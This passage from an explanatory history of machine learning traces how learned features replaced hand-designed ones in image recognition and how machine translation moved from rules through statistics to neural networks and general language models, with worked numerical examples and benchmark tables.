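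*Fisher vectors* improved the second step. Assigning a descriptor to the nearest word loses the difference between the two. This method instead fits a Gaussian mixture, the model that speech recognisers used, to the training descriptors. For each bell curve in the mixture, it records how far the picture's descriptors lie from the curve's centre on average and how their spread differs from the curve's. With 256 curves and descriptors compressed to 64 numbers, this gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per picture.

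A *deformable part model* locates objects using one HOG template for the whole object and finer templates for its parts, such as a bicycle's wheels. Each part can shift from its usual place, with a penalty for shifting. The score for a location is the sum of the template matches minus these penalties.

All of these systems were hybrids. They learned the vocabulary, the templates and the classifier's weights from data, but people designed the descriptors and decided how the steps fitted together.

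### Convolution, pooling and backpropagation

HOG subtracts the pixel value to the left from the one to the right by applying a small filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1. A convolutional network also starts by applying small filters, but it learns their weights.

*Convolution* places the same filter at every position in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. *Pooling* then summarises neighboring results, for example by keeping only the largest. Suppose the filter has the weights −1 and 1, and pooling keeps the larger of each pair of results:

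| Row of pixels | After the filter | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The filter responds where a dark pixel meets a bright one. Moving the edge one pixel to the right, as in the second row, does not change the pooled output, but moving it one pixel to the left does, because the edge crosses into the other pair. Real filters are two-dimensional, and each layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output, so later layers can respond to combinations of edges. Because every position shares the same weights, the network has far fewer weights to learn, and a filter it learns in one corner works everywhere.

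*Backpropagation* works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, so that gradient descent can adjust all the layers together. Suppose the network's answer is 0.5 times the first pooled value plus 0.5 times the second. For the top row of the table, the answer is 0.5, but it should be 1.

- The squared error falls at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 as the answer rises.
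- The second pooled value counts half towards the answer, so the error falls at a rate of 0.5 as that value rises.
- That value came from the filter's third position, where the pixels were 0 and 1. The rate is therefore 0.5 × 0 = 0 for the filter's left weight and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for its right weight.

With a step size of 0.1, the right weight rises from 1 to 1.05. The output weight on the second pooled value has a rate of 1, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The answer is now 0.6 × 1.05 = 0.63, which is closer to 1. When several positions of a filter affect the answer, the method adds up their contributions.

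### From handwritten digits to photographs

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 had convolutional layers but no way of training them on labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes. Girshick and colleagues write that such networks were common in the 1990s and then went out of fashion as support vector machines spread. For two decades researchers used convolutional networks to detect faces and pedestrians, typically with only two convolutional layers.

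One obstacle to learning features was the shortage of data. Caltech 101, an early standard collection, had 101 categories, and researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 pictures of each. The 2010 PASCAL VOC contest had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures. A network with millions of weights can memorise so few examples. The engineered pipeline needed less data because people had already decided what its descriptors should measure.

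Computation was the other obstacle. LeCun's digit images had 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 numbers, while a photograph large enough to show objects clearly has hundreds of times as many. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random weights. In their view, the networks had lacked only labelled data and computing power. They had a stake in this explanation, but their result is good evidence for it, since the main ideas in their network dated from the 1980s.

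The data came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group began publishing in 2009. Its creators collected pictures from the web and paid online workers to check the labels. By August 2014 it had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. The annual ImageNet contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), began in 2010 and had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. The main measure was the *top-5 error*, the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. Graphics processors supplied the computing power.

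### The ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2015

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | SIFT and a hand-designed texture descriptor, encoded, with an SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors with linear SVMs | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional networks | 6.7% |
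| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Convolutional networks | 3.57% |

The 2015 figure comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The categories changed somewhat between 2010 and 2012, so small differences between those years mean little.

AlexNet, named after Alex Krizhevsky, had eight layers, five of them convolutional, and 60 million weights. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used Fisher vectors. The 15.3 per cent came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole of ImageNet. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's own data gave an error of 16.4 per cent. A single such network had an error of 18.2 per cent, still eight points lower than that of the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

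Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a network on the pictures from the 2010 contest, which allow the cleanest comparison with older methods. The lowest error rate with engineered features was 28.2 per cent in the contest and 25.7 per cent afterwards, while the network's was 17.0 per cent. Engineered features were still improving, but their gain of 2.5 percentage points was much smaller than the network's 8.7-point lead.

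Several newer techniques helped. The network replaced the usual tanh activation function with max(0, *x*), which made a small test network learn six times faster. *Dropout* switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, so that units could not rely on particular other units. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of possible training pictures by 2,048. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. All their experiments suggested that they could improve the results just by waiting for faster processors and larger datasets. Sutton published a similar argument seven years later.

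The network's first layer learned 96 filters, most of which responded to edges at particular angles or to patches of color. SIFT and HOG had measured much the same things, so their designers had started in the right place. The network's advantage probably came from its higher layers, for which nobody had managed to design good features. Removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when the network was allowed only one guess per image.

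Twenty-four teams entered the contest in 2013, more than in its first three years combined. Most of them used convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly all entrants did.

Many accounts call ResNet's 3.57 per cent error rate superhuman because human error is about 5 per cent. The human figure comes from one person, who practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1 per cent wrong. Another annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0 per cent wrong. More than a third of the first annotator's mistakes came from fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's more than 120 breeds of dog. GoogLeNet had much less trouble with breeds, but it often missed small or thin objects, which the annotator never did. As with the 2016 claims about speech recognition, the comparison depends on the test and on how carefully the humans prepared.

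### Object detection and features that transfer

Researchers at the 2012 ImageNet contest workshop argued over whether AlexNet's success would carry over to finding objects in a scene. Progress on PASCAL VOC, the standard test for this, had been slow since 2010, and teams were making small gains by combining existing methods. PASCAL VOC also had far too few labelled pictures to train a large network.

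Girshick and colleagues avoided this problem with R-CNN. An existing hand-designed method proposed about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain objects. The program stretched each region to a fixed size, a network like AlexNet turned it into 4,096 numbers, and a linear SVM for each category scored the result. They had first trained the network to classify ImageNet pictures, then trained it further on the small detection set. This second step, called *fine-tuning*, raised the detection score by eight percentage points.

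The measure in this table is mean average precision, which rewards a program for finding every object and penalises false alarms:

| System (PASCAL VOC 2010) | Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG | 33.4% |
| University of Amsterdam | SIFT and visual words | 35.1% |
| Best earlier system (SegDPM) | Part models combined with other methods | 40.4% |
| R-CNN without box correction | Learned | 50.2% |
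| R-CNN | Learned | 53.7% |

R-CNN scored 13 points higher than the best earlier system and 20 points higher than part models, the usual comparison. The Amsterdam system is a fairer test of the features because it used the same proposed regions as R-CNN. R-CNN beat it by 15 points even without its final step, which corrects the position of the box around each object.

R-CNN remained a hybrid system, with hand-designed region proposals and a separate classifier. It also needed careful tuning, since changing the rule for which partly overlapping regions counted as negative examples could lower its score by four or five points. Engineered features lasted slightly longer in detection than in classification. The winner of ImageNet's first detection contest, in 2013, still used hand-designed color descriptors and visual encoding, with a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. It scored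 22.6 per cent, and R-CNN later scored 31.4 per cent on the same task.

At about the same time, Jeff Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley used AlexNet's features without further training. A simple classifier on top of them did very well at recognising types of scene and telling closely related species apart, among other tasks. This removed much of the remaining case for engineered features, because a team with only a few hundred labelled pictures, too few to train a large network from scratch, could now reuse one trained on a million pictures of other things.

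### Brooks's objection

A week after Sutton's essay appeared in March 2019, Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *A Better Lesson* that computer vision did not support it. His main example was convolution, which people designed because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this from scratch would require many times more computation for training.

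He also gave an example of knowledge the networks lacked, in which one read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's real color under different lighting. The networks had not learned to do this from tens of millions of pictures. Someone could collect more labeled pictures until they did, but he saw that as another way of building in knowledge. He said the same of the work people do to design each network and its training, and called it "sleight of hand" not to count that work.

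Krizhevsky and colleagues, who developed AlexNet, wrote that no dataset was large enough to specify the problem of recognising objects, so a model needed a lot of prior knowledge, and that convolutional networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". They also built in a little knowledge about lighting by randomly shifting the colors of each picture during training, because an object stays the same when the light changes. This lowered the error rate for the model's top guess by over a percentage point.

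Brooks's argument about data is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as building in knowledge. Labelling a picture "stop sign" takes human knowledge, but the labeller doesn't have to know how anyone recognises a stop sign. Designing SIFT and HOG did require theories of how recognition works, and the networks replaced those theories.

### Vision transformers

The claim about convolution was easier to test, and Google researchers did so within two years. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a *transformer*, a network developed for translating text, to pictures with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer works as follows:

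1. It cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. It turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector by multiplying them by learned weights.
3. It adds a learned vector for the patch's position. Attention by itself ignores order, as *What DINO saw* (2026) explains, so without this step the network could not tell a picture from a jumble of its patches.
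4. In each layer, every patch uses attention, as in speech recognition, to draw on information from all the patches, near or far.

A convolutional network can combine only neighboring pixels in its first layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine any of them in its first layer, and its position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are neighbors. Apart from cutting up the picture, the developers used its two-dimensional layout only to adjust the position vectors for pictures of a different size.

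Leaving out this knowledge hurt vision transformers when data was scarce. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, they were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both types on random samples from a private Google collection of 303 million labelled pictures. A small transformer did much worse than a comparable ResNet when trained on 9 million pictures, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

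Trained on the full collection, the largest transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. This barely beat the 88.5 per cent of the best convolutional network, but training took about a fifth of the computation. In a more controlled comparison, transformers needed between a quarter and a half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Brooks had expected that doing without convolution would require enormously more computation, but at this scale it required less.

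Giving the transformer a ResNet's output instead of raw image patches helped small models slightly and made no difference to large ones. Hand-made features had played a similar role in backgammon and Go, where they helped most when training was limited. The transformers also learned some of what convolution builds in. Neighboring patches ended up with similar position vectors, and some parts of the early layers attended mainly to nearby patches, while others attended to the whole image.

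These results answer Brooks's point about convolution but not his point about data, since the experiment relied on 303 million labelled pictures. They also don't show that design stopped mattering for people with less data. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) reports that a small transformer can learn to attend to nearby patches from a moderate amount of data if the training includes CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. The researchers produced this behaviour through their choice of training method instead of building it into the network, which is the kind of shift in human work that Brooks described.

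### What the models of 2025 and 2026 build in

Labels are no longer essential for learning good features. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer from Meta with 7 billion weights. It was trained without labels, on 1.7 billion pictures according to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). Methods of this type train a network to give matching descriptions of different crops and altered versions of the same picture. DINOv3 beat specialised systems at finding and outlining objects, with its weights frozen and only an added module trained for each task.

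People still made many of the decisions behind it:

- **Patches and positions.** The network cuts pictures into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It calculates each patch's position from its coordinates, whereas the original vision transformer had to learn a table of positions, as *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes. DINOv3 therefore has more two-dimensional geometry built in than its predecessor of 2020.
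- **Alterations.** Developers choose crops and color changes that leave the content of a picture the same, so the training method contains their knowledge of what doesn't matter in a picture.
- **Data.** Meta's team selected the training pictures with automatic tools and mixed in some from ImageNet.
- **A repair for long training.** In large models, the descriptions of individual patches got worse as training went on. The team added a training objective, *Gram anchoring*, that preserves the pattern of similarities between patches.

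In the last of these, scaling up made something worse until people found the cause and designed a remedy. But the remedy constrains only how the patches relate to one another, and nobody specified what the network should detect in them.

Convolution is also still used. Meta trained smaller convolutional networks, called ConvNeXt, to imitate the large transformer, for users with less computing power. The *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compares models at labelling every pixel in outdoor scenes. A ConvNeXt trained with a method like DINOv3's scored 70.4 per cent, against 68.6 for the same design with a different form of pretraining. Both beat SwinV2-Giant, a supervised transformer with 3 billion weights, which scored 66.1. A DINOv3 transformer with 840 million weights did best, at 74.7. In this comparison, how a network was trained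 mattered more than its size, though the models differed in too many ways to show how much the architecture contributed.

A larger training set does not always produce a better model, either. *TIPSv2* (2026) presents a model that learns from pictures together with text. At the largest size available for both models, it beat DINOv3 on four of six tests. It did so even though the DINOv3 model used to teach the smaller versions had six times as many weights as its TIPSv2 counterpart and had trained on 15 times as many pictures.

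## Rules, statistics and neural networks in machine translation

The leading method in machine translation changed twice, whereas in computer vision learned features replaced designed ones in a single step. Programs built on linguists' rules led from the 1950s. Programs that learned statistics from existing translations overtook them in the 2000s, and neural networks overtook those programs in about 2016.

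In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that used 250 words and six rules to translate selected Russian sentences, and its backers expected practical systems within a few years. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), set up by US government agencies to review the field, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. American funding then largely stopped for more than a decade, which nearly ended the rule-based period early.

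SYSTRAN was one of the survivors. The US Air Force used it to read Russian from 1970, and the European Commission began developing its own version in 1976. *SYSTRAN Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (Pigott, 1993) describes SYSTRAN's Hungarian-born inventor, Peter Toma, as an idealist who saw machine translation as a contribution to world peace.

### One sentence through a transfer system

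SYSTRAN began as a largely word-by-word program and moved towards the *transfer* design, which has three stages. A simplified example is the French sentence "Les enfants manquent à Marie", literally "The children are lacking to Marie":

1. **Analysis.** The program looks up each word. "Les" can be an article ("the") or a pronoun ("them"), and a rule picks the article because a noun follows. Other rules find the verb ("manquer"), its subject ("les enfants") and its indirect object ("à Marie").
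2. **Transfer.** A bilingual dictionary replaces "enfant" with "child" and "manquer" with "miss". A rule attached to "manquer à" swaps the roles, so that Marie becomes the subject and the children the object.
3. **Generation.** English rules put the subject first, make the verb agree with it, and form the irregular plural. The result is "Marie misses the children."

The swap is correct here and wrong in most other sentences with the same verb:

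| French | English | What the rules must do |
|---|---|---|
| Marie manque le train | Marie misses the train | Keep subject and object as they are |
| Les enfants manquent à Marie | Marie misses the children | Swap them |
| Marie manque de temps | Marie lacks time | Choose another verb and drop "de" |
| Marie manque à sa parole | Marie breaks her word | Recognise a fixed expression and don't swap |
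| Il manque deux pages | Two pages are missing | Drop "il" and make the pages the subject |

The second and fourth sentences have the same grammatical structure, so the rule for "manquer à" needs a list of exceptions such as promises and duties. Thousands of common words behave like this. Every new rule could also spoil a sentence the program had translated correctly. Developers had to redo much of the work for each pair of languages, because transfer rules, unlike analysis and generation rules, apply to only one pair. The European Community had nine official languages by 1986, which makes 72 directions of translation.

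### How IBM's models learned a dictionary

The IBM group that had brought statistics to speech recognition began work on translation in 1987. It reused its noisy-channel formula and trigram language model, treating the English sentence as the message and the French sentence as a distorted version of it. It also needed a translation model to estimate how likely an English sentence was to produce the French one. According to Jelinek, nobody on the team spoke French at the start. They chose French because it is relatively close to English, then found a large supply of translated text in the Hansards, the proceedings of Canada's parliament, which appear in both languages.

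A pair of sentences shows that they mean the same thing, but not which words correspond. The group built five models of this hidden *alignment*. Model 1, the simplest, learns only the probability that a given English word produces a given foreign word. Suppose the training text consists of two pairs, "the house / das Haus" and "the book / das Buch". There are three German words, so Model 1 starts by giving each a probability of 1/3 for every English word. It then repeats two steps:

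1. Share the credit for each German word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to the current probabilities.
2. Add up each English word's credits and divide by their total to get new probabilities.

In the first round every split is even. "The" earns half the credit for "das" in both pairs, which makes 1, plus half for "Haus" and half for "Buch". Its probability of producing "das" is therefore 1/2 = 0.5, and its probability of producing "Haus" is 0.25. "House" produces "Haus" with probability 0.5, because it has only two German words to explain. In the second round, "house" is thus twice as good an explanation of "Haus" as "the" is, and "the" earns only a third of the credit for "Haus". The same happens with "Buch", so the new probability for "das" is

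1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.6

| Round | "the" produces "das" | "the" produces "Haus" | "house" produces "Haus" | "house" produces "das" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With further rounds, the probabilities of the correct word pairings move towards 1. The method needs no dictionary because it relies only on "das" appearing in both pairs while "Haus" and "Buch" appear in one each.

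Model 1 ignores word order. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) explains what the other four models add. Model 2 learns which positions in the English and French sentences tend to correspond. Model 3 learns how many French words each English word produces, since "not" usually becomes two ("ne … pas"). Model 4 makes the alignment depend on word classes, which another statistical procedure creates automatically. Model 5 rules out impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same place. The group trained the models in order, starting each from the previous model's results, because only Model 1 is certain to reach the best solution from any starting point. Training on 2.2 million sentence pairs took about 3,600 processor-hours on 15 workstations, or ten days if all of them ran continuously.

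Candide, the system built on these models, still combined statistics with rules. On unprocessed text, the models had to learn separately that "speaks" is "parle" and "speak" is "parlent", which wasted data. IBM therefore used the models within an analysis, transfer and synthesis design much like SYSTRAN's. Before training, the program reduced verbs to their infinitives with a tense marker, replaced names and numbers with placeholders that it translated by rule, and rearranged English to look more like French. "My aunt's pen" became "dummy-article pen 's my aunt", which follows the order of "le stylo de ma tante".

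### Candide against SYSTRAN

ARPA, which was funding Candide, tested it against SYSTRAN on French news and financial articles. White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, describe the method of 1993. Eleven native speakers of American English rated how well formed each sentence was (fluency) and how much of the meaning of an expert's translation it contained (adequacy). They also answered questions using only the machine's version (comprehension). All scores run up to 1:

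| Evaluation | Measure | Candide | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fluency | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| 1992 | Adequacy | 0.575 | 0.686 |
| 1993 | Fluency | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| 1993 | Adequacy | 0.670 | 0.743 |
| 1993 | Comprehension | 0.729 | 0.813 |

Candide produced better English, but SYSTRAN conveyed more of the content. This roughly fits their designs, since Candide had a statistical model of English sentences and SYSTRAN had a dictionary that people had been extending for two decades. The test also put Candide at a disadvantage because it was only in its fifth year and had been trained mostly on parliamentary debates.

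The next evaluation, in January 1994, included more commercial systems, which relied on rules at the time. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that one of them, XLT, beat Candide on fluency (0.554 to 0.524), adequacy (0.786 to 0.638) and comprehension (0.851 to 0.781). Candide overtook SYSTRAN on comprehension (0.781 to 0.684), but this is weak evidence, because the fall in SYSTRAN's comprehension score from 0.813 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that SYSTRAN had improved on every measure since 1993.

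Six years after IBM started, rule-based systems still conveyed meaning better, but the gap was closing. In IBM's own test on short sentences from the Hansards, Candide translated 45 out of 100 correctly in 1992 and 62 a year later. Berger and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of Candide's errors came from failing to find the sentence its models rated highest. The rest came from the models, so more search would have helped little.

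### From words to phrases

Two leading members of the IBM group, Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, left for a hedge fund in 1993. IBM's models spread more widely after participants in a 1999 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University wrote free software for training them. All five models built translations word by word, a weakness researchers were working on by then. For example, the German phrase "es gibt" means "there is", but its individual words mean "it" and "gives".

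*Phrase-based* translation uses short sequences of words as its units:

1. The IBM models align the words of every training pair, once in each direction.
2. The program collects every pair of sequences that fit together, meaning that no word inside the pair aligns with a word outside it.
3. It estimates the probability of each phrase pair from how often the pair occurs.
4. To translate a new sentence, it divides the sentence into known phrases, translates each, and tries different orders. A beam search keeps the best partial translations.

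A candidate translation's score is a weighted sum of several numbers, including the phrase probabilities, the language model's probability and a penalty for moving phrases far from their original positions.

In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003), Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu tested whether linguistics could improve step 2. They kept only sequences that form a unit in a grammatical analysis, such as a noun phrase, and the translations got worse. The restriction threw out useful pairs like "es gibt" and "there is", much as the handwritten filters in early selective chess programs discarded good moves. Koehn and his colleagues also found that phrases of up to three words gave most of the benefit.

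### BLEU and the end of SYSTRAN at Google

ARPA's panels were too slow and expensive for daily use. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic score, BLEU, which counts how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4)

Each *p*ₙ is the share of the translation's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and *b* is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new rules on Monday" and the program writes "laws" instead of "rules". Seven of its eight words match, as do five of seven pairs, three of six triples and two of five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.125 and its fourth root is 0.595, which researchers usually write as 59.5. A program that writes "the committee approved no new rules on Monday"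 still scores 50, although it has reversed the meaning. Such misleading scores matter less over thousands of sentences, and BLEU allowed developers to test a change within minutes. They could also tune a statistical system's weights to raise BLEU directly.

Google offered SYSTRAN's translations on its website while it built its own phrase-based system. In a 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Google's system came first in both Arabic and Chinese. Its BLEU score for Arabic was 51, against 11 for SYSTRAN. But Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU badly underrated SYSTRAN compared with people's judgements, because a rule-based system often picks acceptable words that aren't in the reference translation, whereas a statistical system learns the typical phrasing of its training text. Google still replaced SYSTRAN with its own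 system in October 2007 for the remaining languages that used it.

Google's particular advantage was scale. In a 2007 paper, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained n-gram models on up to two trillion words. They smoothed the models with a formula so crude that they named it "Stupid Backoff", and found that with enough text it worked almost as well as the best method available. The basic idea of statistical translation had hardly changed in the 20 or so years since IBM began, and researchers had needed that time mainly to accumulate text and computing power.

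### Encoders, decoders and attention

Phrase-based systems handled local wording well but had trouble moving words over long distances, for example to the end of a German clause. They also consisted of many separately built parts. In 2014 several groups replaced all these parts with one neural network trained on sentence pairs.

In the first version, an *encoder* reads the source sentence word by word and updates a list of numbers, its state. A *decoder* starts from the final state and writes the translation one word at a time, each time giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the human translation. Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used this design to reach a BLEU score of 34.8 from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The design has a bottleneck, because the encoder has to fit a sentence of 50 words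 into the same fixed-length list of numbers as a sentence of five.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the bottleneck with *attention*, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. As in the speech recognisers that later adopted the method, the decoder draws on a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, here one vector *h*ⱼ for each source word. The weights αⱼ come from scores *e*ⱼ for how relevant each source word is to the next word of the translation:

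αⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ)

*c* = Σⱼ αⱼ *h*ⱼ

In the earlier example, "Les enfants manquent à Marie", the English sentence starts with "Marie", the last French word. If the scores for the five French words are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 4, the exponentials are 1, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 and 54.6, and "Marie" receives a weight of 54.6/63.8, or 0.86. For the next English word, the decoder computes new scores, which should favor "manquent". A small network calculates the scores and learns together with the rest of the system. Attention serves the same purpose as IBM's alignments, but the system recalculates it for each sentence in context, and no one has to define what an alignment may look like. The program contains no rule for swapping the two sides of "manquer à", so the network has to learn the swap from examples.

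In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network built almost entirely from attention instead of word-by-word reading. It beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two BLEU points and trained faster.

### The crossover of 2015 and 2016

Results from the annual evaluation now known as WMT (the Conference on Machine Translation) show the change. In 2015 a neural system from the University of Montreal shared first place for English to German with a statistical system from Edinburgh that used grammatical trees. A rule-based system from the company PROMT ranked in the next group, ahead of several statistical ones, so rules were still competitive for this pair eight years after Google had dropped them. In 2016 Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight directions, and in seven of them human judges ranked its system first or joint first among those trained only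 on the official data.

Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues compared neural and phrase-based translations of English talks into German, produced in 2015. The neural output needed 26 per cent less editing than the best phrase-based output and contained about half as many word-order errors. A phrase-based system's penalty for moving phrases long distances does the most harm to word order.

Google switched its Chinese-to-English service to a neural system in September 2016, and other languages soon followed. Yonghui Wu and colleagues at the company reported that the new system reduced translation errors by an average of 60 per cent. This figure measures how much of the gap in ratings between the old system and human translators the new one closed. Bilingual raters scored isolated, fairly simple sentences from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human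 translators 4.64, a 60 per cent reduction in the gap. The gain was still large, and it came about two years after the first competitive neural results.

### Too little text

Neural translation beat phrase-based translation on language pairs with a lot of training text. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems on samples of different sizes. With 0.4 million words, the neural system had a BLEU score of 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 24.1 million, the neural system was slightly ahead, by 25.7 to 24.7. With the full 385.7 million, it scored 31.1, while a phrase-based system whose language model had learned from two billion extra words of Spanish scored 30.4.

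The neural system also failed differently from the phrase-based one. When trained on the smallest sample, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. A phrase-based system builds its output from translations of the actual words, so it produces clumsy sentences that still contain some of the content. Koehn and Knowles also saw neural systems produce fluent output unrelated to the source when tested on a different kind of text from their training data.

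The crossover point depended on how the neural system was configured. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that the usual settings suited large datasets. With a smaller vocabulary, stronger protection against overfitting and other adjustments, a neural system could beat a phrase-based one on far less text than Koehn and Knowles had found necessary.

### General language models as translators

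Since 2024, the strongest translators at WMT have mostly been large language models not built for translation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in nine of 11 language pairs. The best participant entry, Unbabel's Tower70B, a language model tuned for translation, won in eight. Tower70B came first for every language in the automatic ranking, probably because it chose its outputs with the same metric the organisers used for scoring.

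The pattern was stronger a year later. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. Professional human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. The organisers had deliberately picked difficult texts. The table gives human ratings out of 100 for translations from English:

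| Target language | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Online service "B" | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 78.0 | not rated |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 | 60.2 | not rated |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 | 67.2 | 75.6 |

NLLB is Meta's dedicated translation network for 200 languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in the category for open models with at most 20 billion weights. Its developers had trained it to score well on automatic metrics, and like Tower70B it did better on those than with human judges. Data still matters, as Koehn and Knowles found. Every system fell well short of the human translator in Icelandic, which has few speakers, and no system produced usable Maasai. But the human translation into Maasai also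 scored below 10, so the Maasai results are weak evidence about the quality of the systems.

A language model's size also matters. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) compares language models small enough to run on a user's own computer with dedicated translation systems. The best small model, with 14 billion weights, scored lower than the best dedicated system for every target language on chrF++, which counts shared sequences of letters and words. The average gap was 2.6 points for Romance languages and 7.3 for Germanic ones. The difference was not statistically significant for Spanish, where the best dedicated system was an NLLB network with a tenth as many weights. Some of the other gaps were smaller on COMET, a learned metric.

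The newest entries add search on top of learning. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used general language models in all 23 translation directions of the 2026 evaluation. For each passage, a model writes a translation, then further versions that try to improve on it. Language models then compare every pair of candidates, which takes 45 comparisons for ten candidates, and the one with the most wins becomes the answer. On the previous year's test, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and taking the highest.

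## From grammars and hand-chosen features to pretrained language models

Translation programs could learn from documents that people had already translated for other purposes. Programs that analyse language had no similar supply of examples, because people only label things like the subject of each verb when researchers ask them to. Linguists therefore stayed central to this work for longer, first writing grammars and later annotating examples and helping choose features. Most of that became unnecessary between 2011 and 2018, as neural networks began learning from plain text instead.

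### Grammars, ambiguity and coverage

*Parsing* a sentence means working out which words form phrases and how the phrases fit together. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a line of Groucho Marx's, "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", and a miniature grammar that includes these rules:

- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase is a pronoun, or a determiner ("an", "my") followed by a nominal.
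- A nominal is a noun, or a nominal followed by a prepositional phrase.
- A verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase, or a verb phrase followed by a prepositional phrase.
- A prepositional phrase is a preposition followed by a noun phrase.

After building the phrase "in my pajamas", a parser can attach it in two places. The third rule joins it to "elephant", so the elephant is in the pajamas. The fourth joins it to "shot an elephant", so the hunter is in them. The grammar allows both analyses and has no rule for choosing between them.

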